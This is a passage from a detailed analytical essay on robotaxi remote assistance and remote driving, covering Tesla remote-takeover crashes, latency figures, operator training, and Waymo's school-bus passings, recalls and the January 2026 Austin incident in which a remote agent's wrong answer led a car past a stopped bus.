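The five cases do not show how risky remote driving is. Electrek notes that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out the interventions that ended well. Playtech's *Cinci accidente Tesla Robotaxi ridică întrebări despre cine conduce, de fapt, mașinile* points out that five known crashes do not mean all takeovers end this way. Tesla does not disclose the number of takeovers, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often they end in a crash.

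Even a crash rate would be hard to interpret, because remote drivers take over in places where the software has already got stuck. Tesla's ADS has also crashed in tight spaces. Among the crashes Alvarez lists, it reversed into an electricity pole at 1 mph after encountering a blocked alley, and it clipped a parked tow truck with its mirror at 4 mph. No company has published a fair comparison, which would give remote drivers and remote assistants the same stuck cars and count both the collisions and the cars still stuck afterwards.

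Whatever protection Tesla's ADS provides during remote control, it did not stop these cars from hitting a fence, a barricade, a stump, an SUV and a dumpster. In its letter, Tesla describes limits on speed and acceleration but does not say whether the ADS will brake for an obstacle that the remote driver has missed. Such braking would combine some of the advantages of remote advice and remote driving. If the ADS braked for a cloud of steam, however, the car would be stuck again, so the developer would have to let the remote driver override the braking, perhaps only at walking pace and after looking again.

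The speed limit has kept the damage small. A car at 10 mph has a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph, and the two August crashes and the Houston one caused only property damage. But a low limit does less to protect a person whom neither the car nor the operator has seen. The Cruise car in San Francisco never exceeded 7.7 mph while dragging a woman.

### Waymo's 2 mph prompt and its Event Response Team

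Waymo has a prompt that tells a car to leave a fast lane at 2 mph, which moves the car more directly than a suggested path does. According to the company's letter, the car creeps forward only a short distance at fixed steering angles until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, the prompt had not been used outside training.

At 2 mph, a car takes between five and six seconds to move one car length of 5 metres. The agent cannot steer freely round an obstacle during that time, so the tool is useless for most stuck cars. The restriction also prevents much of what can go wrong in remote driving, because the agent has few steering decisions to make and so few chances to make them late or badly.

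Electrek considers this almost exactly the situation in Houston, but the comparison is too generous to both remote driving and Waymo. Waymo's tool is for a car that other vehicles might hit at full speed, whereas the Houston car was at the end of a quiet residential road, where waiting posed little danger and getting out required more than a short, slow move. In a dead end, a Waymo agent would presumably suggest a path, and if the ADS rejected it, the company would have to send someone.

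Waymo does not call the prompt remote driving. Whether that is correct under SAE International's definitions depends on who watches for obstacles while the car creeps. The prompt is a forceful kind of advice if the ADS watches and can stop the car, but if the agent has to watch, the agent is performing part of the driving task. Waymo says in general that its ADS stays in control, but does not describe how that works for this tool.

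Only Waymo's Event Response Team may use it. These American staff are the company's most experienced remote workers, and they also handle collisions. When a car detects a possible collision, an alert should reach them in about 100 milliseconds so that they can confirm whether one happened.

However, Waymo designs the ADS to pull over once it detects a collision, without waiting for that confirmation. This is worrying given the Cruise crash and Koopman's advice that a car should stay still when it has lost track of a pedestrian. Waymo's cars may have another check for a person underneath, but its letter does not describe one. A fast alert cannot help if the car moves before anyone has looked at the video.

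### Why delay matters more for control

A remote driver sees the road after a delay because the camera video takes time to arrive. The driver then takes time to react, and the command takes time to reach the car. Latency covers the two transmission delays.

A reasonable figure for the round-trip delay is 0.3 seconds, twice Waymo's American median of 150 milliseconds for a one-way trip, though Waymo does not drive its cars remotely. Suppose the remote driver takes one second to react, and the car then brakes at 4 m/s², as in the earlier example of a safe following distance. The table shows how far the car travels from when an obstacle appears until the car stops.

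| Speed | During the 0.3 s delay | During the reaction | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 0.9 m | 0.1 m | 1.3 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 4.5 m | 2.5 m | 8.3 m |
| 30 mph | 4.0 m | 13.4 m | 22.5 m | 39.9 m |

At 30 mph, a robotaxi travels the length of a small car during the delay alone. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph it travels 1.3 metres, enough to turn a near miss into a collision in a car park. At 2 mph the delay makes little difference unless the gap is very tight. The low speed limits on both Tesla's and Waymo's tools therefore make sense.

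Delay complicates steering more than it complicates stopping. A driver steers by making a small correction, seeing what it does and adjusting. With a delay, the driver has to decide whether to make a second correction before seeing the effect of the first, and may turn too far and then have to correct in the other direction. A variable delay is probably even harder to handle, since the driver can't learn how long to wait.

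Senator Edward J. Markey's office says in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, its report on the seven companies' answers, that research suggests a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It cites a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. A single threshold is a rough guide, because a car travels fifteen times as far during the same delay at 30 mph as at 2 mph. The office also says that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote advice.

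Remote advice tolerates delay better than remote driving because the ADS handles whatever needs a fast reaction. If a child runs out while an agent is considering the cones, the car brakes without waiting for an answer. The agent also takes much longer to think than the signal takes to travel. If the exchange lasts five seconds, a nearby cyclist riding at 12 mph covers about 27 metres before the answer arrives. An extra 100 milliseconds of latency adds half a metre.

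An agent's advice will therefore usually be based on a picture that is seconds old, however fast the network is. A check at the moment the car moves protects the cyclist. Motional says its ADS evaluates the surroundings at that moment, and May Mobility has controls that stop a vehicle from carrying out expired commands. An expiry time is simple and works even when the software cannot tell that an answer has become wrong. If it is too short, though, the car will discard good answers and have to ask again.

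### The companies' latency figures

Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked each company for average and worst-case figures, and followed up when the companies' letters were vague. His office's report lists these one-way times.

| Company | Typical latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms | not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not published |
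| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | not published |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | not published |
| Zoox | not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | not published | not published |
| Tesla | not published | not published |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because Waymo's are medians and May Mobility gives a range. Motional's figures for the two directions differ greatly, perhaps because video takes much longer to compress and send than a short instruction does. Quoting only the faster direction would make its system look nearly four times as fast.

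May Mobility's two figures show why average latency is not enough to judge a remote connection. Its typical latency is among the lowest, but its worst case is several times higher and 50% longer than Zoox's. A car may be most likely to need help in places where the network performs poorly, such as beside a crowded stadium.

Markey's office thinks that even these delays could make advice dangerous, because a car in trouble may need an answer within tenths of a second. No remote human could reliably respond that fast, even with no latency, because the person first has to look at the scene and understand it. A car that needs advice that quickly has a fault that a better network won't fix. The office makes a stronger point when it says that, without any rule, each company has had to set its own limit.

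Waymo and the office also disagree about how much distance affects latency. Waymo argues that a signal's route through the network matters much more, and points out that its American centres have the same latency although they are over 1,000 miles apart. The office replies that the overseas figure is two-thirds higher. Light travels through glass fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so it takes at least 55 milliseconds to cross the 11,000 kilometres or so between California and the Philippines. Both sides therefore have a point, since distance accounts for about half of the extra 100 milliseconds. The extra delay hardly matters in an exchange that lasts seconds, but it would matter for remote driving.

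Tesla's missing figure matters most, because Tesla is the only company here whose staff steer the cars. According to Thubron, Tesla told California's regulator that domestic staff have better network connectivity than staff abroad. Without a number, that comparison is little help in judging whether the connection is good enough for driving.

### When the connection fails

If the connection fails while an assistant is giving advice, the ADS is still driving and only has to get the car somewhere safe. Nuro, Waymo, Zoox and Motional each say in their letters that their vehicles do this without help.

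The office of Senator Markey considers this a concession that the cars rely on remote people. The service does rely on them. Motional, for example, brings a car to a safe state after a lost connection partly because the company wants to know what its fleet is doing, so a long network failure could end a trip even if the road ahead is clear. But a car that needs a connection to continue a trip doesn't necessarily need one to avoid a crash. The office's better objection is that the car might be unable to reach a safe place without advice, because an ADS that is wrong about where the road is may also be wrong about where the shoulder is.

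Losing the connection is more urgent during remote driving because the operator is steering the car. If a car travelling at 10 mph takes half a second to notice that the commands have stopped and then brakes at 4 m/s², it covers 2.2 metres before braking and 2.5 metres while braking, nearly a car's length in all. The ADS could take over the steering during that time, but the operator may be driving because the ADS could not find a way forward. Tesla checks the connection before its cars accept commands, but does not say in its letter how quickly a car stops if the connection fails during a manoeuvre.

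Companies also prepare for failures at their remote centres. Waymo's four centres can take over each other's work, and Zoox can transfer a session to another centre, for instance during a fire drill. A transfer delays advice while the new assistant looks at the scene. If the car were being driven remotely, the company would need to stop it before the transfer, since a new driver cannot safely take over in the middle of a turn.

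### Training people to answer or to drive

An agent may spend only seconds on each car, and every call begins with an unfamiliar scene. Waymo trains agents for this in a simulator, using recordings of real events. It certifies them separately for each type of request, and according to the letter to Markey, the system matches a car only with an agent who holds the right certificate. Agents must requalify every six months. Separate certificates suit advice well, because an agent good at spotting a closed lane may be poor at drawing a path for reversing.

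Motional's training takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. May Mobility's trainees start in simulations, then use real vehicles on private roads, and then on public roads under supervision. Tesla, whose staff may have to steer remotely, includes behind-the-wheel training and prefers applicants who have done ride-hailing or similar work in vehicles. None of the letters states how much practice Tesla's staff get at driving with delayed video, a skill that ordinary driving doesn't require.

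Shifts vary considerably for similar work. Aurora's specialists work 12 hours, by day or night, for three or four days at a time. May Mobility's agents do just under seven hours of active work and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's staff typically spend 7.5 hours in the seat. Waymo's shifts last nine hours, and one runs from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Its agents can log out whenever they are tired and the system reassigns their tasks, whereas a remote driver cannot log out in the middle of a manoeuvre.

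The companies do not give error rates by shift length, so it is unclear whether Aurora's 12 hours are too long. Quiet periods may matter as much as shift length, because an assistant who gets a difficult request after an hour without any could be less alert than one who has been answering steadily. Tesla uses software to monitor for signs of inattention, and May Mobility and Aurora restrict personal devices in the work area.

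How a company measures its staff can also affect their answers. Waymo scores agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional also measures how long an agent takes to resolve a request. Quick answers matter when a car is blocking traffic. But if a wrong answer could put a car among road workers, a second look is usually worth a few seconds of delay, and a target for handling time discourages agents from taking one.

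Waymo partly offsets this by removing an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, until the agent has had remedial training. Aurora investigates what caused an error and may change its tools or procedures. It also forbids retaliation against staff who report safety concerns. Aurora's approach seems more likely to uncover a confusing screen or a badly worded question, since retraining one agent doesn't fix the problem for others. May Mobility turns sessions that went badly into simulations so other agents can practise on them, though it dismisses agents whose mistakes are severe or recurring.

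The strongest outside check on any of these programmes is a 2025 audit of Waymo's by TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. Its auditors spent several days at a remote assistance centre and assessed the training and whether the work counted as remote assistance or remote driving. Waymo reports that its policies and practices complied with the industry's best-practice document. Waymo does not mention any measurement of how often its agents gave a wrong answer or how often a car followed one.

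## Does correcting one case at a time work?

The main argument for correcting problems one at a time is that engineers have to solve each problem only once. A human driver who gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus may learn from it, but other drivers don't, whereas Waymo can correct its whole fleet at once. In November 2025 it took twelve days to update 3,067 cars that might pass a stopped school bus, according to its filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Education Week (2026) reported that in January 2026 Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, described the company's software as "continuously improving".

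Critics doubt that engineers will ever finish the list of special cases. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what other critical hazards Waymo and its competitors might have missed that will show up as they expand to more cities. He expects end-to-end learned software to have trouble with fairly rare situations that have their own rules, such as a stop sign on the side of a school bus, which doesn't mean the same as one on a post.

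Whether correcting one case at a time works depends largely on how rare each kind of problem is. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and each occurs once in 100 million miles on average. A fleet driving six million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late November 2026, would cover 312 million miles in a year and encounter about 96% of the kinds. If each kind occurred only once in a billion miles, the same fleet would encounter about 27% of them in a year, and most of the problems it met the following year would be new.

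### Estimating how many problems are still unseen

Nobody knows the true frequencies, because a company's records contain only the problems it has already seen. Statisticians have a way round this called the Good-Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It gives the chance that the next problem will be of a new kind:

$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

- $N_1$ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.
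- $N$ is the total number of problems recorded.

If a company has recorded 1,000 problems, and 40 kinds appeared only once, the chance that the next problem will be a new kind is about 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%. If we treat each of the 1,000 problems in turn as the last to happen, 40 of them are unlike any of the other 999, so the next problem should be new about as often.

This result implies that if engineers permanently fixed every kind of problem they had seen, problems per mile would fall by about 96%. The total would fall by less if the fleet grew. Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week in October 2025 and three times as many a year later, so the remaining 4% per mile would come to 12% of the original weekly number. The estimate also counts all problems equally, whether a scraped bumper or the death of a child.

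The calculation assumes that future problems come from the same mix as past ones, and that one problem does not make another more likely. Expanding to new cities changes the mix, so records from Phoenix can't show how often Waymo's cars will have trouble with an unfamiliar kind of junction in a city where they have never driven.

The assumption fails when the software changes, even if the cars keep driving in the same places. An update can make a car fail in a situation that earlier versions handled correctly thousands of times. Koopman similarly points out that much of the mileage used to support safety claims may come from software that the cars no longer run.

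The company also has to notice its problems and sort them into sensible kinds. If engineers count passing a bus from a side street and passing one head-on as separate kinds, more kinds will appear only once. Splitting the same 1,000 problems so finely that 200 kinds appear only once would raise the estimate from 4% to 20%.

### The school-bus passings of autumn 2025

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a school bus that was letting children off. The bus had its red lights flashing, a stop arm out on its left and a crossing arm extended at the front. School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing* quotes the federal regulator's description of what the car did next. It stopped, then steered briefly right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front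 near the children, and drove away down its left side, past the stop arm.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. It judged the likelihood of earlier similar incidents "high", based on its contact with Waymo about the incident and the number of miles the fleet was driving.

Evidence of more incidents came from Austin, Texas, where school buses carry cameras that film passing cars. By late November the school district had documented 19 illegal passings by Waymo cars. In one, the car drove past "while the student was still in the road", according to a district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025). Atlanta's public schools recorded six more, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Koopman notes that the Atlanta reports depended on somebody happening to see the car. The total for both cities is therefore probably too low,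 and a city without cameras might have no record of a problem.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure its cars would obey the law. On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo in an email whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Shepardson reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that Waymo refused the district's request.

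According to Koopman, only 2% of the human drivers caught by Austin's cameras offend again. If the Waymo fleet counts as one driver, it reoffended at least 18 times. The comparison is a little unfair, since a fleet meets far more school buses than any one person does. But a company that wants credit for teaching all its cars at once also has to accept that they repeat each other's mistakes.

### A courtesy rule that overrode the stop

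Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and filed it five days later. Its explanation to NHTSA describes a conflict between two reasonable behaviours. Waymo's cars stop for school buses, but they also try not to hold up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A car that had stopped, or was stopping, for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, so it drove on to clear the way.

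Waymo says the existing courtesy feature caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The new predictions made the software more likely to classify a car as being in the way. The rule about school buses had not changed. Advocates of written rules fear this kind of side effect from retraining, but written rules would not necessarily have prevented it, because a faulty prediction can trigger a written exception too.

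Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September its monitoring detected the first case that Waymo now attributes to the fault, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. In October engineers investigating a rise in such cases found the cause, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The cars received it between 5 and 17 November. With the correction, they should no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The update also included other school-bus improvements, which Waymo did not describe.

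The correction was complete about two months after the faulty software was widely deployed. That is quick for a car recall, but children were getting on and off buses during that time.

FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* reports that the school district had videos of 20 passings since the first week of classes in August, but Waymo's explanation covers only software dated 20 August or later, most of which reached the cars in September. Some cars may have received that software early, or the August passings may have had another cause, which the November correction would not have removed.

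### Passings after the correction

According to School Bus Fleet, the school district told Waymo that five of the passings happened after the company had reassured the district about the problem in a letter of 5 November. Koopman concludes that Waymo has had "two failed fixes". The five passings are weaker evidence than they seem, because Waymo was still rolling out the correction to its fleet until 17 November. Waymo knows of 12 citations that resulted from the fault, the last on 14 November, so at least some of the cars involved may not yet have had the new software.

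Later passings are harder to explain that way. techyes' *Waymo school buses probe* reports that the district told reporters of one on 1 December. The page is an unofficial copy of other outlets' news, but the date would explain why the district's count had risen from 19 to 20 by 5 December.

Two more robotaxis passed school buses in January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes both incidents in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a car passed a bus after a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. On 14 January, another passed a bus on a route for children with special needs. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause for either incident by March, and Koopman expects its final report to take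 one to two years.

The 12 January passing looks like the earlier ones on a bus camera, but it seems to have had a different cause. Waymo could therefore have completely fixed the conflict with the courtesy rule and still had cars passing school buses. An engineer might fairly record this as solving an old problem and finding a new one, but the school district had asked for the cars to stop passing its buses.

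On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. The agency will also try to find out what caused those later incidents. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the query replaced the October 2025 evaluation and that the total number of incidents is not public.

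The correction may have helped even if most of the passings came after it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that NHTSA counted 25 passings in the two months before the correction and 40 in the roughly nine school months after it. The monthly number would have fallen from 12.5 to 4.4, or by 64%. If the cars were also driving twice as many miles on average, passings per mile would have fallen by 82%. That would be a real improvement, but the single correction would have fallen far short of solving the problem for the whole fleet.

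Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is some evidence that later changes worked, since Austin's cameras caught many cars in 2025. But those eight months include the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to catch the car and report it. The recall query was still open in late November.

Waymo probably has the data to settle much of this. Peña said that its cars met thousands of school buses every week. If they meet 3,000 a week and wrongly pass one in 2,000, the chance of no wrongful passes in two weeks, or 6,000 encounters, is only 5%. Two weeks without one would therefore be good evidence that the rate had dropped. Before the recall, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). If the answer were published with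 the number of wrongful passes, the cars could be compared with human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that they are perhaps ten times worse than humans. Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before deciding on the recall, but the filing does not include them.

If the cars meet thousands of school buses a week, these encounters are not the rare events that worry the critics. The difficulty came from a familiar situation going wrong again, apparently for more than one reason, so no Good-Turing estimate would have predicted it.

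### Whether other corrected faults came back

According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Waymo had recalled its cars six times by June 2026, including earlier recalls for faults involving utility poles and towed vehicles. Two more recalls followed in November. The table covers the faults whose later history is clearest and the latest correction.

| Fault | Correction | What happened next |
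|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains | New software on all cars by 26 December 2024 | No second recall for this fault among those to June 2026 or in November |
| Passing school buses | New software on all cars by 17 November 2025 | More passings, and a recall query |
| Driving into floods on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive, from 20 April 2026 | Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets |
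| Entering freeway roadworks | Operating limits and other measures after the April 2026 incidents | Seven cars entered roadworks on 18 May |
| Entering freeway roadworks | New software on all cars by 29 June 2026 | Three cars entered roadworks in early November, and Waymo filed another recall |
| Misjudging officers' hand signals | New software on all cars by 6 November 2026 | Too recent to judge |

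Waymo's work on collisions with gates and chains is the developers' strongest example of correcting one case at a time. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo had identified the weakness and started on improvements before the regulator asked about it. The last collision listed was on 11 December 2024, when Waymo was still installing the final version of the software across its fleet. Waymo wrote that this version "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but did not say how many happened in the months after every car had it. There has been no second recall for this problem, which suggests that it has at least become rare.

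A closed gate may also be easier to handle than a school bus, because a car should not drive through one in any city, whatever anyone nearby is doing. The right response to a school bus depends on its lights, its stop arm, the direction the car is coming from and sometimes state law.

Waymo corrected for flooding differently, by limiting where its cars could drive. The Washington Times (2026) reported that on 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed down, drove in and was swept away. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. In its May filing, Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing a permanent remedy. Until that was ready, it had to rely on the operating limits, which depend on its knowing where water will collect. The May pauses described in CBS News'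 *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* suggest that it did not know this well enough, although some of the streets involved may have been slower ones that the recall did not cover.

Waymo's handling of freeway roadworks is the clearest case of a fault coming back. After the April incidents in Phoenix, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures, but the Bay Area incidents followed in May. When Waymo first filed the recall with NHTSA in June, it promised software improvements without describing them. In the July version, it specified that, besides slowing the car, the new software recognises freeway roadworks better and gives them more weight against other hazards.

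Just over four months later, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited these "recurring incursions" when it banned Waymo from the state's freeways, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The state also cited an incident the following day, when a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The June software had improved how cars responded to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in roadworks. Police can also slow traffic outside roadworks, so the correction might not have covered this incident.

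Waymo filed the November problem as a new recall involving "unusual circumstances" and had no remedy ready at the time, according to The Straits Times. A spokesperson called the two November recalls "standard steps" as the company expands into more complex environments, in a statement in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The technical causes in April, May and November may well differ, but for a road crew they are the same event.

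These cases are too few to show what usually happens after a fault is corrected, especially since faults that return attract more attention than those that disappear. They suggest that a correction lasts better when the situation looks much the same each time. Corrections for roadworks seem to have covered only the layouts that had already caused trouble, and later crews placed their cones differently.

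### Fewer requests for help

If corrections work, cars should also need less help. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in March 2026. This may reflect improvement, but the share would also fall if remote interactions for other reasons increased.

Suppose Motional's cars asked for help 1,000 times over a given distance in 2022, 900 times because of static obstacles and 100 times for other reasons. If the other reasons still led to 100 requests over the same distance in 2026, a 6% share for static obstacles would mean only about six requests, and total requests would have fallen by almost 90%. But if static obstacles still led to 900 requests and the other reasons led to 14,100, the share would also be 6%, and the cars would be asking for help fifteen times as often.

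The favourable example is probably much closer to the truth, given the driving improvements that Motional credits for the drop, but the company could have removed the doubt by giving requests per mile for both years. A change in where the cars drove would also affect the figures, because a quiet suburb has fewer badly parked vans than a city centre.

Waymo claims that requests per mile have fallen materially. This is the right quantity to measure, but Waymo doesn't say how far it fell. A fleet of 20,000 cars would need far fewer remote agents after a 90% fall than after a 10% fall. The rate also depends on how readily the cars are set to ask for help.

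### Fewer crashes per mile

Crash rates are harder to change by adjusting a threshold, and they currently favour the developers. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company had also put many more cars on the road.

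Waymo's own comparisons with human drivers are more favorable. Around the time of the school-bus recall, the company claimed 80% fewer crashes causing injury and 91% fewer causing serious injury, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. It also claimed 92% fewer for pedestrians, which matches the "twelve times fewer" in Peña's statement to FOX 7 Austin. These figures are self-reported and about a year old, but even if the true reductions were half as large, many people would have avoided injury.

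It is less clear that correcting one case at a time produced these results. A computer never gets drunk or looks at a phone, so it should avoid many ordinary crashes without any special cases. The fall in the crash rate over time is better evidence, but it could partly reflect a change in where the cars drive. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so adding freeway miles can lower the average crash rate even if the cars drive no better on either kind of road.

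Crash rates also leave out almost all the events in this dispute. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the November freeway closures. A fleet could pass a stopped school bus every week and still have an excellent crash rate. Even if one of its cars killed a child while passing a bus, the rate would barely change, but few parents would accept a low crash rate as a justification.

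A company can keep its robotaxis out of a situation until it has evidence that they can handle it. Without that option, it would be hard to reject the trade-off that a commenter on Koopman's article asked about, in which robotaxis are much safer overall but worse in a few rare situations. Koopman suggests using safety drivers, or avoiding school buses with the help of existing software that tracks them. He also wants states to consider penalty points for automated drivers, so that repeated violations would force a company to stop driving in those conditions. In Austin, that could have meant keeping robotaxis away from schools for a few hours each day while the rest of the service ran as usual. Waymo imposed comparable limits on itself after the San Antonio flood and the freeway incidents of April and May, but not for the school buses.

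## Does the vehicle catch a wrong human answer?

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, asked a remote agent about the bus's signals, got a wrong answer and drove past the bus. Waymo and its competitors say that the automated driving system (ADS), not the remote human, makes the final decision. In this case the ADS did make the final decision, and it accepted the wrong answer. Keeping robotaxis away from Austin's schools at pick-up time might also have prevented this incident.

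### What the companies promised

Zoox made the broadest promise, writing in its letter to Markey that even if the remote human is looking at stale video, the robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". No developer can fully keep this promise, because a car that could always detect such conflicts would not need guidance.

The other companies promised less. Waymo wrote that its ADS is designed to refuse "path suggestions that are unsafe", and that it checks this in every software release cycle. Motional gave an object in the planned path as an example of a risk that would stop its car. Nuro says its ADS is designed to override input that could create a safety risk, and Interiano says much the same about Aurora's trucks. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that every company gave this assurance, but Tesla did not promise in its letter that the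 ADS would reject a bad suggestion.

Markey had also asked for details of any crash, near miss or disengagement that remote assistance contributed to. Motional reported no such crash or near miss. Waymo replied five weeks after the Austin event, withheld its answer as confidential and did not mention the event. The NTSB published its account of the event two weeks later.

### East Oltorf Street, 7:55 a.m.

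According to the NTSB, the westbound bus had stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended on the driver's side. The street has two through lanes in each direction, no central divider and a 35 mph speed limit. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The Waymo car, which had nobody inside, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop.

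Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on the Waymo car's right, and the agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and a car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo car, without a crash.

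The car had already stopped, so it would have done better not to ask.

School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the evidence. The NTSB reported that a human gave a wrong answer, but it had not determined a probable cause, and the software that acted on the answer could be part of that cause. The article also implies, though the NTSB does not, that the car asked for help because other cars were passing the bus. If that is correct, the software may have treated other drivers' lawbreaking as a sign that the bus's signals were off.

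The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines does not explain this error. Markey's office asks whether the agent held an American driving licence, whether a slow connection delivered outdated information, and why the car followed the advice. A slow connection seems an unlikely cause. Waymo's typical delay is a fraction of a second, and several cars went by while the bus stood there, so video from before the stop arms came out would probably have been many seconds old.

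It is still unclear what the agent saw. The cars passing between the bus and the Waymo car could have briefly hidden the stop arms, and a strobing light is dark part of the time. The agent might also have misread a clear picture. The NTSB does not say how long the agent looked, whether they rewound the video, or how confident the car's software was that the signals were active.

Waymo's public replies don't answer these questions. The company said it was cooperating with the investigation and running tests with the school district to better understand stop-arm lighting patterns, according to School Bus Fleet. That could help the car recognise the signals by itself, but it doesn't explain why the car deferred to the agent. Later in January, Peña said Waymo was confident its cars performed better around school buses than human drivers, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo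 robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Five other cars also passed this bus, so that may be a low standard. The NTSB has since added a passing on 25 March to the same investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

### Why a collision check misses a false fact

Waymo has not published how its planner uses an agent's answer, but a small rulebook of the kind Censi and colleagues describe can show how the vehicle might fail to catch a wrong one. Suppose the rules, from highest to lowest priority, are to avoid collisions, to stay stopped for a school bus with active signals, and to make progress. A 1 marks a violation.

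| What the software believes | Option | Collision | Passes an active school bus | No progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals active | Stay | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Signals active | Pass | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Signals off | Stay | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Signals off | Pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the software treats the school bus's signals as active, it chooses to stay because passing would break the school-bus rule. If it treats them as off, neither option breaks that rule, and it chooses to pass because passing makes progress. The agent's answer changes which option the software chooses without changing the ranking of the rules or the path.

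The collision column is zero throughout because the lane beside the bus is empty, so a collision check rejects nothing. If a child ran out, the column would change and the car would brake. But drivers have to stop for a school bus whether or not they can see a child, because by the time one appears it may be too late to brake.

Waymo drew a similar distinction when it recalled its cars over the earlier passings, which it blamed on a courtesy rule and not on remote staff. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company telling regulators that the sensors that detect and avoid people "remained fully functional while driving past a stopped school bus". This is somewhat reassuring about collisions, but it also means that a car's collision protection can work as designed while the car breaks a law meant to protect children.

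### What the car could check against

A remote agent can give the car a bad path, a wrong fact or an outdated answer, and the car needs different evidence to catch each.

| Error | Example | Evidence on the car | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad path | The path crosses a cyclist's route | Measured distances, road edges, the cyclist's predicted movement | The sensors miss an object, such as a stump hidden in grass |
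| Wrong fact | "No active signals" while the stop arms are out | Images of the arms and lights, children near the bus, the car's own reason for stopping | The software lets the answer overwrite what the cameras detect |
| Out-of-date answer | The bus driver switches on the signals after the agent has looked | Anything that has changed since the video the agent saw | The software looks only for new obstacles |

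The software can catch an out-of-date answer about a rule only if it stores what the answer was about. If an agent correctly says that a bus's signals are off, the car should discard that answer as soon as it detects a flashing red light. An expiry time would also help, but the driver could switch on the signals a second after the agent replies, before the answer expires.

A wrong fact is the hardest of these errors to catch because the car asked about something it was unsure of, so its own evidence may be weak. Weak evidence is still worth keeping, since the car in Austin had seen enough to stop.

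### How much weight a "No" deserves

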